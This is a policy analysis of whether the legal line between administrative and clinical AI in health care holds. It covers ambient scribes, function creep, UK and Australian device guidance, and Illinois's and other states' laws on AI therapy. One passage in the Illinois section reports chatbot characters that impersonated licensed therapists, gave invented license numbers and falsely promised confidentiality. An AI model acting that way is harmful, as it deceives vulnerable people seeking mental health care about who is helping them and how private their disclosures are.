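# Does the Line Between Permitted Administrative AI and Prohibited Clinical AI Hold in Practice?

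## What the line between administrative and clinical AI is, and how it can fail

Hospitals, clinics and insurers use administrative AI for paperwork and logistics, such as scheduling, billing, transcription and drafting notes. Clinical AI diagnoses, recommends or delivers treatment, or produces output that clinicians rely on for those decisions. Many laws, device regulations and hospital policies allow administrative AI with few conditions and restrict or ban clinical AI. The distinction is easy to apply to a program that books appointments or one that reads retinal scans for signs of disease, but much harder to apply to software that does paperwork about medicine. The best-known example is the ambient scribe (UK regulators say "ambient voice technology"), which records a consultation and drafts the clinical note.

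### One consultation

Suppose a 61-year-old woman tells her doctor that she has felt tired for two months and gets breathless on the stairs. In passing, she mentions that she takes ibuprofen most days for a sore knee. The doctor examines her, says that she may well be anemic, and proposes a blood count. An ambient scribe on the doctor's computer records all of this.

The scribe produces a transcript, which nearly everyone would call paperwork. It then drafts a summary for her electronic health record (EHR), the digital chart clinicians use to document care, place orders and support billing. The summary is six lines long, so it leaves out most of the conversation and may leave out the ibuprofen. That would matter because ibuprofen can make the stomach bleed, and slow bleeding is a common cause of anemia.

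The scribe then matches the doctor's word "anemic" to a billing code. If the doctor had never mentioned anemia and the software had inferred it from tiredness and breathlessness, the code would amount to a diagnosis. A clerk could fill in the order form for the blood count that the doctor proposed, but if the software adds a test of iron stores that nobody mentioned, it has recommended an investigation. Finally, a panel appears beside the note with the words "consider gastrointestinal bleeding". This is clinical decision support, meaning software that gives clinicians patient-specific information or recommendations for a decision, and it is clinical AI by any definition.

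The recording, the language model and the screen may be the same throughout, so it may be unclear where the administrative work ended. The UK's device regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), works through very similar steps in *Ambient voice technology-enabled products* (2026). Broadly, the MHRA treats the work as administrative while the software adds no clinical information and a clinician reviews the result. The matched code and the blood count form therefore count as administrative, but the extra iron test and the remark about bleeding do not. Australia's regulator, the Therapeutic Goods Administration (TGA), draws nearly the same line, at clinical content that the health professional did not state. A summary that leaves out the ibuprofen can still count as administrative in both countries, because an omission adds no clinical information.

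*AI, Health, and Health Care Today and Tomorrow* (Angus, Khera and colleagues, 2025), the report of a meeting convened by the medical journal JAMA, sorts health AI into clinical, consumer, business operations and "hybrid" tools. It classes scribes as hybrids, rather than as purely clinical or administrative, because a scribe that writes notes and bills may also suggest possible diagnoses for the doctor to verify.

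### Two views of the line

Supporters of a clear line cite practical needs. In HTN's *MHRA clarifies regulatory medical devices status of ambient voice technologies* (2026), Lawrence Tallon, the MHRA's chief executive, describes health service organizations, suppliers and clinicians all asking where the regulatory line is. A clear line means that software that suggests diagnoses has to meet safety and performance requirements, while tools that only take notes can be adopted without waiting for certification. A clinician reads and corrects each draft, so a person remains responsible for the record and the decision.

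The line can also be defended on principle. The MHRA compares such products to software that reproduces a medical text on a screen. A doctor may use the text to reach a diagnosis, but copying it is not diagnosing. The agency treats a summary of a meeting between clinical experts in the same way. If influencing a decision were enough to make something a medical device, textbooks, referral letters and arguably telephones would all qualify, and regulators could not concentrate on the products that carry the most risk.

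The Royal College of Physicians' *RCP expresses concern over MHRA decision* puts the opposing view most directly. It calls scribes "inference machines" because they select what is important enough to include rather than simply copying. Where a summary informs a diagnosis or treatment, the college finds it difficult to deny that the software is giving decision support "in all but name". This view rests on the claim that documentation is already part of clinical reasoning, which researchers have examined through fieldwork on electronic records. A doctor who chooses to write "ibuprofen most days", for example, has probably begun to think about bleeding. If the claim is right, software that selects what to record carries out part of that reasoning, whatever its maker calls it.

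The two camps also disagree about responsibility. Supporters of the line see the clinician's review as the safeguard that keeps a human in charge. The college sees it as a burden because, when a scribe outside device regulation omits something and a patient is harmed, more of the responsibility falls on the individual clinician and the hospital, and less on the manufacturer. Doctors and patient advocates in BMJ Group's *AI scribes* similarly complain that the MHRA is relying on doctors to judge the accuracy of products they have not been trained to assess.

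Both sides would regulate the suggested diagnosis. The college objects to leaving any of these products outside device regulation, but its argument is mainly about the summary, and so depends on whether a busy clinician will notice what the software left out. Automation bias matters a great deal here. Angus and colleagues describe it as favoring an automated system's suggestions while overlooking information that contradicts them. Omissions are especially hard to catch because nothing on the page looks wrong and the doctor has to remember what is missing. But a doctor typing up notes at the end of a long day might also have forgotten the ibuprofen. The fair comparison is between the software's summaries and the notes clinicians actually write, and no definition can settle how they compare.

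The TGA partly accepts the college's view. In its example of an administrative tool that drafts discharge letters, the software must not determine what is relevant from the patient's record. The MHRA's matching example has no such condition.

### What "prohibited" means

The word "prohibited" covers rules of quite different force. A legislature can ban a use outright. Illinois, for example, lets AI write therapy notes but not give therapy. Device law keeps a product off the market until the manufacturer has met the requirements for medical devices, and then allows the same use. In Australia, for instance, a supplier breaches the Therapeutic Goods Act by selling a device that is neither on the national register nor exempt from it.

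A health system can also make its own rules. A hospital might buy a scribe and switch off its suggestions, even though the law would allow them. England's National Health Service used to admit scribes to its registry of approved suppliers only if they were registered as Class I devices, the lowest risk class, according to the Royal College of Physicians, which objects to the MHRA's change of position.

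Different rules on administrative and clinical AI bind different people. Device law mainly binds manufacturers and depends on a product's intended purpose, meaning the use its manufacturer claims for it. The MHRA therefore holds that misuse by a user does not in itself give a product a new purpose, although it expects manufacturers to design against misuse they could reasonably foresee. So a doctor who asks a note-taking tool for a diagnosis may be breaking hospital policy while the tool remains an ordinary unregulated product, and whether the line has held depends on which rule is meant.

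### Function creep and three kinds of drift

Scholars of technology and law have long used "function creep" to describe systems that outgrow their purpose. In *The concept of function creep*, Koops (2021) observed that hundreds of publications a year used the term, but nobody had written a paper on the concept itself. He defined it as an "imperceptibly transformative" and therefore contestable change in a data-processing system's "proper activity".

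In this definition, a system's proper activity is what it is rightly for, which may be less than everything it can do. A change is transformative only if it alters the kind of activity, rather than adding more of the same. It is imperceptible when people mistake it for a small extension of what came before, and contestable when there are reasonable grounds for objecting to it. In the consultation above, each output goes only modestly beyond the one before, but by the end the software has gone from recording the doctor's thoughts to supplying some of them.

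Koops also uses this point to distinguish function creep from ordinary innovation. Systems often acquire new uses, and most of these trouble nobody. Koops argues that function creep is a qualitative change that people have not sufficiently acknowledged as one, so the discussion it calls for does not take place.

An expansion can therefore be good for patients and still be creep. The panel that mentions bleeding might lead the doctor to ask about painkillers and find an ulcer early. Despite its criticism, the Royal College of Physicians wants scribes to do more. It expects the greatest benefit from tools that work inside the electronic record and help clinicians order the right tests, but it worries that a lightly regulated market will leave hospitals with products that cannot work together. Angus and colleagues point out that the health effects of AI tools often go unmeasured, partly because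 nobody requires the measurement, so it is hard to know whether a given expansion helps.

Kornweitz argues in *Change as a trace of dominant norms* that developers build algorithmic systems to be repurposed, so creep is how such systems normally work, and calling it an exception suggests a degree of control that nobody has. The MHRA gives this some support, noting that scribes increasingly rely on flexible technology that lets manufacturers quickly add more complex uses. If Kornweitz is right, approval on one date gives little assurance about the same product a year later. But a system that could easily change purpose has not necessarily done so. Kornweitz reports that Koops's remedy is to assess a system's functioning regularly and to justify or limit any change, which seems just as sensible if creep is normal.

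The single word "creep" does hide some differences, and three kinds of drift are worth keeping apart:

- Added functions are new capabilities that the supplier or owner gives to an approved tool. For example, an update puts a "suggested diagnoses" button into a scribe that a clinic bought for its notes.
- Off-purpose use occurs when users apply an unchanged tool to tasks outside its approval. For example, a doctor asks the scribe's chat box, which is there for rewording letters, what could explain the breathlessness.
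- Decision influence occurs when a tool that people use exactly as approved still changes diagnosis or treatment. For example, a colleague reads the six-line summary a month later, sees no ibuprofen, and looks elsewhere for the cause of the anemia.

Koops's definition fits added functions best. It can be stretched to cover off-purpose use, and Kornweitz notes that new functions may be introduced deliberately by designers or accidentally by users. It fits decision influence poorly, because the software's function stays the same while clinicians come to rely on it more. Device rules barely cover this kind of drift either. The MHRA holds that a summary may be valuable for clinical decisions without making the software that wrote it a device.

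Software can also influence decisions about care without producing a clinical document. Angus and colleagues give the example of operating-room scheduling software, which could have large effects, good or bad, on how soon patients get urgent surgery. The hospital might see the change in its quality reports and never connect it with the scheduling tool.

### How to tell whether a line has held

Showing that a line held requires evidence about each kind of drift. For added functions, that means a dated record of what the hospital or regulator approved, and a current version of the tool that does nothing more. For off-purpose use, it means usage logs in which staff keep to the approved tasks. Decision influence is the hardest to check, because it requires comparing diagnoses, orders and prescriptions for similar patients with and without the tool. A hospital that has checked only the list of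 functions can conclude only that the functions haven't changed. If it has checked nothing, an absence of complaints is weak evidence that the line held.

A line has been moved openly when someone with the authority to move it announces the change, gives reasons, and leaves others able to object. The UK did this with AI scribes. On the earlier official view, as the law firm Burges Salmon described it, software that summarized consultations for the patient's electronic record counted as a medical device. In July 2026 the MHRA published guidance that puts such software outside device regulation, provided that it only summarizes and a clinician reviews the result. The products had not changed. The move may have been unwise, but it was not function creep, because the regulator made it publicly and the Royal College of Physicians was able to attack it publicly.

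When a tool crosses the line unnoticed, what it does no longer matches what the people responsible for it believe it to be. The clearest case so far is in Australia. Information Age's *AI medical scribes could face Australian regulatory hurdle* (2026) reports that the TGA reviewed the country's 12 most widely used scribes and found that eight had functions likely to make them medical devices. Two more needed further information, and two were unlikely to be devices. Suppliers had originally designed and marketed many of the products for transcription and administrative tasks, and the agency thought some suppliers might never have considered device regulation.

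In The Medical Republic's *TGA flags compliance action on AI scribes as review finds safety concerns* (2026), Tracey Duffy, who heads the TGA's product quality division, described "scope creep" and missing controls for monitoring the products once in use. This is strong evidence that the leading products have added functions. It is weaker evidence that AI influences clinicians' decisions, because Duffy said this was happening but gave no measurement of how often or with what result. *TGA weighs in on AI discussions*, a report from Australia's college of general practitioners (RACGP), adds the agency's description of inappropriate use of AI products by people who had misunderstood what the products were for.

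Doctors could see the new features they clicked on, and suppliers had every reason to advertise them. But the change in what the product had become went unnoticed, and that is the part of Koops's definition that a list of software updates would not reveal.

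## Illinois: AI may write therapy notes but not give therapy

The Illinois General Assembly's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act* (Public Act 104-0054) distinguishes administrative from clinical AI, but only in psychotherapy, and sets fines for violations. It passed unanimously and took effect when Governor JB Pritzker signed it on August 1, 2025. The Act defines the distinction by listing tasks, whereas device law relies on a manufacturer's claims, so it is a good test of how well a list of tasks can separate administrative from clinical AI.

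### What the Act permits and forbids

The Act divides therapy-related work into three categories. Administrative support means scheduling and reminders, billing and insurance claims, and general messages about logistics that contain no therapeutic advice. Supplementary support includes preparing and maintaining client records, including therapy notes; finding outside resources or referrals; and analyzing anonymized data to track progress, as long as a licensed professional reviews the analysis. Therapeutic communication is any spoken, written or non-verbal interaction in a clinical or professional setting that aims to diagnose, treat or address someone's mental, emotional or behavioral concerns. The Act's examples range from advice and treatment planning to reassuring a distressed client.

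Licensed professionals may use AI for administrative and supplementary support if they keep full responsibility for what the system produces and how it uses data. They may not allow AI to:

- make independent therapeutic decisions;
- interact directly with clients in any form of therapeutic communication;
- generate therapeutic recommendations or treatment plans without the professional's review and approval;
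- detect emotions or mental states.

Illinois allows AI to write a treatment plan if a professional reviews and approves it. It bans AI from detecting emotions, even with a professional's review and approval and the client's consent. Software may therefore draft a depressed client's whole treatment plan for the therapist to approve, but it may not report that the client's voice sounds sad.

If a session is recorded or transcribed, the therapist needs the client's written consent before using AI for supplementary support such as notes. The therapist must first tell the client in writing that AI will be used and for what specific purpose. Accepting general terms of use or closing a pop-up window does not count as consent, and the client can withdraw consent later.

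A separate rule applies to companies as well as clinicians. Nobody may provide, advertise or offer therapy to the public in Illinois, through AI or otherwise, unless a licensed professional conducts it. The Act defines therapy as any service that aims to "diagnose, treat, or improve" mental or behavioral health. It exempts religious counseling, peer support, and self-help materials that do not claim to offer therapy. Each violation carries a penalty of up to $10,000, depending on the harm and the circumstances, and the state must hold a hearing before imposing it.

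The Act's list of licensed professionals runs from psychologists and social workers to music therapists and psychiatric nurses, but it expressly leaves out physicians. Since the four prohibitions bind licensed professionals, a psychiatrist seems to escape them. But only licensed professionals may offer therapy, so on a literal reading a psychiatrist could not offer it at all. ATA Action (2026), the advocacy affiliate of the American Telemedicine Association, asked legislators to clarify that physicians may offer therapy. Legislators can hardly have meant to stop psychiatrists from practicing psychotherapy, so it is more sensible to read the Act as exempting physicians. Even then, a psychiatrist and a psychologist in the same clinic would be using the same software under different rules.

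### Four gray areas

*Artificial Intelligence in Mental Health Services Under Illinois Public Act 104‐0054* (Szoke, Pridgen and Held, 2025) describes several uses of AI that the Act does not clearly classify as permitted or prohibited. All three researchers work in psychiatry at Rush University Medical Center in Chicago, where the Act applies.

For example, suppose a therapist asks a client to complete a daily "thought record", an exercise in writing down and examining a difficult thought. With the client's consent, an AI tool uses the session transcript to write the client a summary that includes the assignment. The Act's clause on client records supports allowing this, since the summary records what happened in the session. But the summary also tells the client to do a therapeutic exercise, and the Act counts "providing guidance, therapeutic strategies, or interventions" as therapeutic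 communication.

The therapist could read the summary and send it personally, which should satisfy the ban on direct interaction between the software and the client. That may not be enough, because supplementary support excludes any task that involves therapeutic communication, whether direct or not. Szoke and colleagues ask whether it would help if the software quoted the therapist word for word. It should, since the advice would then be the therapist's own, but the Act doesn't settle the point.

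They also describe text messages that ask clients whether they have done their homework. Earlier research linked such messages to greater compliance, but only when clients received praise for finishing. An automatic reminder looks administrative, but automatic praise, which appears to be what makes the messages work, is much harder to defend legally because it goes straight to the client and resembles the Act's "behavioral feedback intended to promote psychological growth".

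A tool that listens to a session and alerts the therapist when the client's words or tone suggest a need for further suicide-risk assessment is harder to classify. The Act's list of supplementary tasks is open-ended, and the therapist receives the alert and decides what to do, which supports allowing the tool. But the Act also bans AI from detecting emotions or mental states, even with human review. The clause on data analysis does not exempt the tool, because it covers only anonymized data and an alert must identify the client.

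How the tool works may matter here. Finding a phrase the client spoke is close to searching a document, while inferring despair from a tone of voice is detection on any ordinary reading. Szoke and colleagues think such alerts could make clients safer, but they cite research on the tools' potential, not evidence that alerts prevent deaths. If they are right, the Act forbids a safety measure in guarding against other risks.

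In mood check-ins, software asks clients between sessions how they are feeling. Reminding a client to fill in a questionnaire is administrative support, and Szoke and colleagues read the Act as allowing AI to chart anonymized questionnaire scores without consent. But the Act treats direct interaction "for the purpose of understanding or reflecting" a client's emotions as therapeutic communication. A fixed form that collects a score from one to ten is probably permitted, but a chatbot that asks the same question and replies "that sounds hard" is not, because it offers empathy. Software that chooses its next question based on the last answer falls between these two cases.

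Intake forms mix administrative and clinical questions. Insurance details and preferred appointment times are administrative, while questions about sleep, appetite and drinking gather information a therapist needs for a diagnosis. The client-records clause might cover recording the answers, but an interaction "intended to diagnose" is therapeutic communication, which AI may not conduct. If the software also uses the answers to assign clients to a course of treatment, it comes close to making an independent therapeutic decision.

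A drafting flaw makes the intake form even harder to classify. The Act defines administrative support as tasks that "do not involve communication," but gives reminders and messages as examples. Colorado and Rhode Island later borrowed the definition but changed "communication" to "therapeutic communication," which is presumably what Illinois meant.

### How a note-taker could grow within the Act

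Writing therapy notes is the supplementary task that the Act most clearly allows AI to do, and a note-taking product can change a good deal and still fall within that category. For example, it would be legal for a product to draft a note from a session recording and then delete the recording, if the client had consented and the therapist corrected the draft.

The Act sets no limit on how long the supplier may keep the transcripts, but it makes the therapist's records confidential and holds the therapist responsible for how the system uses data. Szoke and colleagues propose a stricter standard, which would require evidence that only authorized clinicians can open the transcripts and that the transcripts are deleted according to a retention policy.

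If the transcripts remain available, the software can draw on months of earlier sessions. Reminding the therapist that a client's brother died in March is arguably still record-keeping, but reporting that the client has improved since then is an analysis of progress. The Act lists that task only for anonymized data, and a long-term memory of one client cannot be anonymous. Colorado and Rhode Island dropped the word "anonymized" from the same clause, which makes such a feature much easier to defend there.

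Next the supplier adds "session insights". A list of the topics discussed raises little concern, but a remark that the client seemed anxious whenever the conversation turned to work runs into the ban on detecting emotions, unless the client mentioned the anxiety. Finally, the product drafts a treatment plan. This is the most clinical of these features, but it is easier to justify than the remark about anxiety because the Act lets a therapist use the plan after reviewing and approving it.

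By this point, added functions have turned a transcription tool into one for planning treatment. Much of this drift is lawful, and the therapist's approval is the main safeguard.

Consent offers another check, but a weak one, because the Act has no express rule about when a therapist must ask again. The client agreed to a specific purpose, and agreeing to note-taking does not naturally extend to treatment planning. Colorado General Assembly's *House Bill 26-1195* (2026) lets a single consent cover later sessions unless the purpose or manner of use materially changes. This directly addresses Koops's worry about changes that nobody notices, because the therapist has to notice a change in order to ask. It works only if the supplier tells therapists plainly what an update does.

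### What has happened since August 2025

The Illinois Department of Financial and Professional Regulation (IDFPR) can investigate any actual, alleged or suspected violation, but the Daily Herald reported that in practice it relies on complaints. Mario Treto Jr., the department's head, declined to discuss specific examples with the newspaper but promised to look at "the letter of the law". He told CNN, in a story carried by KTVZ, that the department would review complaints case by case and that companies should consult their own lawyers.

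No fine or case under the Act had become public by early December 2026, so the gray areas Szoke and colleagues described remain, and no published decision shows which reading the department would adopt. Some breaches will also go unreported. Clients can easily complain about a chatbot that calls itself a therapist, but they are unlikely to know that software drafted their treatment plan.

The clearest effect has been that Ash, an app marketed as the first AI designed for therapy, voluntarily blocked users in Illinois. *Illinois Bans AI Therapy. Questions about Enforcement Remain* (Rinehart, 2025) quotes the app's notice, which told users that Ash would not operate there while the state worked out its policy. Fortune (2025) later reported a sharper message that urged users to email their legislators and complained that "misguided legislation" left unregulated chatbots free to cause harm.

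Ash had an obvious interest in making that complaint, but Rinehart, a critic of the Act, raises much the same problem. Many people use ChatGPT for emotional support, although its maker does not market it as therapy. The Act most clearly covers products marketed as therapy, so a company can reduce its legal exposure by describing its product differently. The Daily Herald's report raises the possibility that a website disclaimer might be enough. The Act could also cover meditation and journaling apps, which few people consider clinical, because its definition of therapy includes the word "improve." It is unknown how much the use of general chatbots for therapy has changed in Illinois.

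### The case for the ban, and the missing route to approval

IDFPR's *Gov Pritzker Signs Legislation Prohibiting AI Therapy in Illinois* (2025) gives the state's reasons for the law. Treto argued that people deserve care from qualified professionals, not from programs that gather material from across the internet and produce harmful answers. The release also mentions growing concern about children's use of chatbots. The Consumer Federation of America, which welcomed the law, had led a coalition asking regulators in every state to investigate therapy chatbots on Character.AI and Meta's AI Studio. Its complaint describes characters that impersonated licensed therapists, gave invented license numbers and falsely promised confidentiality. A licensing rule fits this kind of deception well because the offense is practicing without a license, so nobody has to prove that a particular conversation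 did harm.

Social workers also supported the Act. In a fuller IDFPR (2025) release, Kyle Hillman of the Illinois chapter of the National Association of Social Workers described it as strengthening oversight while leaving room for "thoughtful innovation". Rinehart is more suspicious of the professions' interest and points out that the state openly listed protecting therapists' jobs among its aims. That motive does not make the safety argument wrong, but it is a reason to ask whether the ban would end if the safety problem were solved, which the Act does not provide for.

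Szoke and colleagues' main objection is that the Act has no way to decide that a particular tool is safe and effective, so it prohibits a chatbot with excellent trial results just as it does one with none. They would adapt the standard that psychologists have used since the 1990s to identify well-supported treatments. A tool would need at least two randomized trials, or strong single-case studies, in which it did at least as well as an established treatment, with no sign of harm. It would also have to do what its designers intended in 80 to 100 percent of sampled conversations. Approval would cover only the kinds of patients and settings that researchers had tested.

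Therabot, a chatbot that researchers developed to treat anxiety, depression and eating disorders, shows how close such evidence is. The Associated Press reported that users rated it similar to a therapist and had meaningfully lower symptoms after eight weeks than people who did not use it. This is encouraging, but the trial did not compare Therabot with an established treatment. A human also monitored every interaction and stepped in when a reply was harmful or departed from the evidence. One such trial would not meet Szoke and colleagues' standard, and Nicholas Jacobson, who leads the research, called for larger studies. So the objection shows that the Act would not distinguish a proven treatment from an untested one, but not that Illinois is keeping a proven treatment from patients today.

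The Act also has no explicit exemption for the research that could provide the proof. In February 2026 Representative Bob Morgan, who had sponsored the Act, introduced HB 5003 to exempt clinical research at academic medical centers. An ethics board would have to approve each study, the AI could only supplement care from licensed professionals, and the exemption would expire in 2030. The Illinois General Assembly's *Bill Status for HB 5003* (2026) shows that a committee hearing was canceled and that the House sent the bill back to its Rules Committee on March 27.

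ATA Action supported the bill but pointed out that patients could use a tool while researchers were testing it, then would lose access once the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had cleared it. The group proposed exempting cleared products outright, or else letting licensed professionals use them with clients. The inconsistency is real, though the group's members include companies that develop such products.

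### How other states drew the line

Nevada and Utah had already passed laws in 2025 that took opposite approaches. Nevada forbids AI providers to imply that their systems are therapists or doctors, according to *state laws on ai therapy and mental-health chatbots* (Moen, 2026). It also bars systems "specifically programmed" to provide what would count as professional mental health care if a person provided it, with penalties of up to $15,000. Utah allows mental health chatbots, but they must disclose that they are AI, and their suppliers may not sell what users type or use it to target advertisements. These duties apply whether or not a conversation amounts to therapy, so there is less need to decide whether it does.

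Ruder (2026), in *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots*, lists Colorado, Maine, Rhode Island, Tennessee and Vermont alongside Illinois and Nevada. The first five all passed their laws in 2026, and what they ban differs widely. Tennessee's law only prohibits companies from advertising AI as a qualified mental health professional. Maine's is closer to Illinois's. It makes offering AI therapy without a licensed professional an unfair trade practice, according to Becker's Behavioral Health's *5 states restrict AI therapy chatbots in 2026* (2026).

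Colorado, Rhode Island and Vermont wrote their laws after seeing the Illinois text and the complaints about it. Colorado's act, in force since August 12, 2026, settles several gray areas. It lists intake questionnaires and mood rating scales as supplementary support. Session summaries and therapeutic homework fall outside its restrictions if the technology does not diagnose or treat a disorder and clearly discloses that it is no substitute for clinical care. The act also allows therapeutic conversation with a chatbot if the therapist takes part in real time. None of the three states kept Illinois's flat ban on detecting emotions, so a suicide-risk alert to a therapist is more likely to be legal there.

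All three also allow research, but they treat FDA-cleared products differently. The Rhode Island General Assembly's *Oversight of Artificial Intelligence Technology in Mental Health Care Act* (2026) exempts any AI tool that the FDA has reviewed and cleared. The Vermont General Assembly's *An act relating to regulating the use of artificial intelligence* (2026) lets mental health professionals, including physicians, prescribe or recommend such products. Colorado exempts a cleared product only if it does not diagnose or treat mental health disorders. A product cleared to treat depression would seem to fail that condition, although it is the kind of tool that Szoke and colleagues have in mind.

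The states also assign responsibility for the software differently. An Illinois therapist is fully responsible for all of its outputs. A Rhode Island therapist is responsible for clinical judgment and reasonable oversight, but not for "vendor-controlled system design, algorithms, or outputs". The Rhode Island rule is fairer to a therapist who could not have known about a fault, but it gives therapists less reason to check each draft for faults.

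## When regulators count an AI scribe as a medical device

Illinois law separates permitted from prohibited AI by listing tasks, but device regulators look at a product's intended purpose. An ambient scribe becomes a medical device when its manufacturer presents it for a medical use, so two scribes that do the same work can have different legal status.

### How regulators establish a product's purpose

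Under UK law, software is a medical device if its maker intends it for diagnosing, preventing, monitoring, treating or alleviating disease, and similar wording covers injuries. Evidence of that intention comes from the labeling, the instructions and the promotional materials. The MHRA counts websites, online advertisements and sales presentations as promotional materials.

Software does not become a medical device just because a hospital uses it or because it contains a large language model. If a manufacturer's website implies that doctors will diagnose better with its product, the manufacturer has made a medical claim, even if the label says "this product is not for diagnosis." The MHRA regards warnings as the weakest way to reduce risk and wants manufacturers to design it out of the product first.

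Careful wording alone does not keep a scribe from counting as a medical device, because the MHRA also considers what the product does and what a reasonable user would expect of it. But the manufacturer makes the first judgment, and if it decides that its scribe is administrative, it can start selling it without the MHRA's agreement.

### The MHRA's nine examples

In its guidance of July 29, 2026, the MHRA applied this test to nine imaginary scribes.

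| Example | What the scribe does | Medical device? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Transcribes the consultation | No |
| 2 | Summarizes the consultation | No |
| 3 | Sorts information into structured data, such as problem lists and medication lists | No |
| 4 | Suggests clinical codes for terms that someone explicitly mentioned | No |
| 5 | Drafts a letter or discharge summary, sometimes using the patient's record | No |
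| 6 | Summarizes, and offers "generated insights" that include diagnoses or treatments | Yes |
| 7 | Does the same as Example 2, but the maker claims that it guides diagnosis | Yes |
| 8 | Saves its notes without review, decides which tests are needed and orders them | Yes |
| 9 | Drafts a report from dictation and test results, and suggests diagnoses | Yes |

In the first five examples, a clinician reviews the output and the software adds no clinical information. Most are straightforward, but Example 3 is less so because the MHRA lets the scribe show reminders about "potentially missing data", which the clinician accepts or rejects. For the tired woman in the earlier example, a reminder that her medication list is empty would be administrative, but a reminder that the doctor never asked about painkillers would come close to clinical advice.

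NHS England is somewhat uneasy about the same feature. In its *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products*, it asks suppliers to minimize the risk of users getting a scribe to "identify missing consultation components", especially if the product is not a registered device. The two positions are compatible if "missing data" means an empty field and "missing components" means a gap in the doctor's questioning. But a scribe that determines which fields should be filled in for a patient with suspected anemia is, to some extent, identifying both.

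Example 6 shows how the rule on disclaimers works. The manufacturer describes the product as a summarizer, denies that it gives clinical suggestions, and puts a warning beside the insights button. But it also built the button and discusses it in its sales material, so the MHRA counts the product as a device.

The scribe in Example 8 both saves notes without review and orders tests, so the example does not show whether the first feature alone would make it a medical device. Bristows' *New MHRA guidance on regulation of Ambient Voice Technology (AI Scribes)*, a law firm's commentary, concludes that it probably would, since it is hard to call a tool an assistant when no human checks its work. The MHRA has not confirmed this. The answer would matter for a scribe that saves its draft automatically if the doctor has made no corrections by the end of the day.

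In Example 9, the software may give little or no reasoning for its suggested diagnoses, so the clinician has to rely on it. But a scribe that gave full reasoning might still be regulated, because the insights in Example 6 make that product a device whether or not it explains them.

An AI scribe that counts as a medical device is Class I by default, and its manufacturer can declare this itself, without outside review. The scribe moves up to Class IIa, which requires certification by an approved body, if it allows "direct diagnosis". The MHRA's example is software that estimates the probability of a disease, when the manufacturer intends clinicians to rely on the estimate. A product also counts as allowing direct diagnosis if its manufacturer claims that it supports a clinician's diagnostic tasks.

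### The same software on both sides of the line

The MHRA describes the scribes in Examples 2 and 7 as identical in function. It treats the one in Example 2 as office software and the one in Example 7 as a medical device, solely because the latter is marketed with the claim that it "guides diagnosis and treatment planning and improves patient outcomes". A company could presumably stop its scribe from counting as a medical device by removing such a claim from its marketing.

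The maker of a medical device must run a surveillance system after the product goes on sale, investigate problems, and report serious incidents to the MHRA. The maker of the Example 2 scribe has none of these duties under device law, although both scribes would leave the ibuprofen out of the same summaries.

It makes sense to let a company's claims decide whether its product is a medical device, because those claims affect how much harm an error can do. A doctor who has read that a product guides diagnosis has more reason to rely on it, and a hospital may buy it for that purpose. It is also fair to ask a company that promises better outcomes to take on the duties that come with the promise. But doctors can also come to rely on summaries through habit, without any encouragement, and the MHRA's test would not account for that change.

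Buyers expect clinical benefits even from ordinary scribes. NHS England says that the accurate records scribes produce support "better clinical decision-making" and that higher-quality data can improve patient outcomes. NHS England is not a manufacturer, so its statements do not affect any product's status, but a supplier that copied them into an advertisement would be close to Example 7. The rule may also discourage suppliers from studying whether their summaries improve treatment, since they could not advertise a good result without taking on the duties of a device maker.

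European Union law may treat such cases differently. On July 2, 2026, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a dispute over hospital wristbands that staff print with patient data. According to Sidley's *Is my product a medical device?*, the court held that the test for a medical device covers both the manufacturer's intended purpose and whether the product objectively performs a medical function. If a court applied both parts strictly, a marketing claim alone might not make a plain summarizer a device. The law firm Osborne Clarke notes that the judgment also restates the line between administrative and clinical software that the court first drew in *Snitem and Philips France*.

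Bristows points out that the EU has no definitive guidance on scribes yet, despite a referral from the Norwegian authorities. EU device rules apply in Northern Ireland, so a scribe could in principle count as a medical device there but not in Great Britain.

### How the UK moved its line

The MHRA took a different view of summaries in February 2025, in guidance on digital mental health products. It split each product into functions and looked at what the software does with the data in each. Storing data, passing it on unchanged, showing fixed content or doing a calculation that the user can easily check counted as "low functionality". Processing data with AI counted as "high functionality". A function with a medical purpose and high functionality was likely to be a device.

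In a table of examples, the MHRA rated "AI transcriber and consultation summarisers" as high because the summary goes into the patient's record "to help with decisions related to care" and the health professional "may not have time to verify all summaries". Both reasons are hard to reconcile with the MHRA's later position.

NHS England published its first guidance on scribes in April 2025. According to Burges Salmon's *AI-Enabled Ambient Scribing in Healthcare*, a scribe counted as a medical device under the guidance if it produced anything beyond a verbatim transcript and health professionals used that output for a medical purpose. Organizations buying such a scribe had to ensure that it was registered with the MHRA and properly certified. Bristows calls this account of the law "contentious" and says that, in effect, NHS England treated every scribe as a device.

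The MHRA changed the premise of both documents on July 29, 2026, when it published the nine examples and revised its mental health guidance, *Digital mental health technology device characterisation regulatory qualification and classification*. The guidance's entry for summarizers is now an entry for scribes "with suggested diagnoses", whose reasoning the professional cannot review. NHS England removed its own explanation of device law and now refers readers to the MHRA.

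*Ambient voice technology regulation* (2026), from the industry body techUK, stresses that the underlying law has not changed and describes device status for administrative scribes as a "cautionary, interim position". It is correct about the law, but the MHRA did more than correct NHS England's position, because it had itself rated summarizers as high functionality. The MHRA's general method has not changed either, and it still counts processing data with AI as high functionality. It changed its view on whether a summary in the record serves a medical purpose.

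In 2025 the MHRA was worried about time and expected that some clinicians would not check every summary. It has not explained what became of that worry. The scribe in Example 2, from 2026, counts as administrative partly because it provides its summary for a clinician to review before saving it. If the 2025 expectation was right, many scribes will fall outside device regulation because of a check that does not always happen.

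### Warnings about non-compliant scribes

While the stricter reading was in force, NHS England found that many products did not comply with it. On June 9, 2025, it issued a priority notification about scribes. Essex LMC's *Due Diligence for Automated Tools* (2026) summarizes the notification for general practitioners. Practices were not to use products that fell short of NHS standards, and had to assess clinical safety and data protection before using any scribe. The organization or individual using a non-compliant product would be liable for it.

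Summaries of this notification differ on which scribes needed Class I status. Essex LMC, a local committee representing general practitioners, told practices that scribes needed it. SSLMCs, another such body, said the requirement applied to any scribe that summarizes consultations, which would leave out tools that only transcribe.

The national chief clinical information officer of NHS England also wrote to doctors that a number of non-compliant products were "still being widely used in clinical practice", according to Healthcare Management's *Doctors 'using unapproved AI software' to record appointments, investigation reveals*. Patient Safety Learning's *NHSE orders trusts to halt 'safety risk' AI projects* reports an instruction to "pause, reject or stop engagement" with suppliers that did not meet the standards.

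For *Trust Me, I Might be a Medical Device*, researchers searched the web, procurement portals and the MHRA's register between November 1 and 15, 2025, and found 118 products marketed as health care scribes. Nine explicitly claimed to be Class I devices, and the researchers could confirm six of those on the register.

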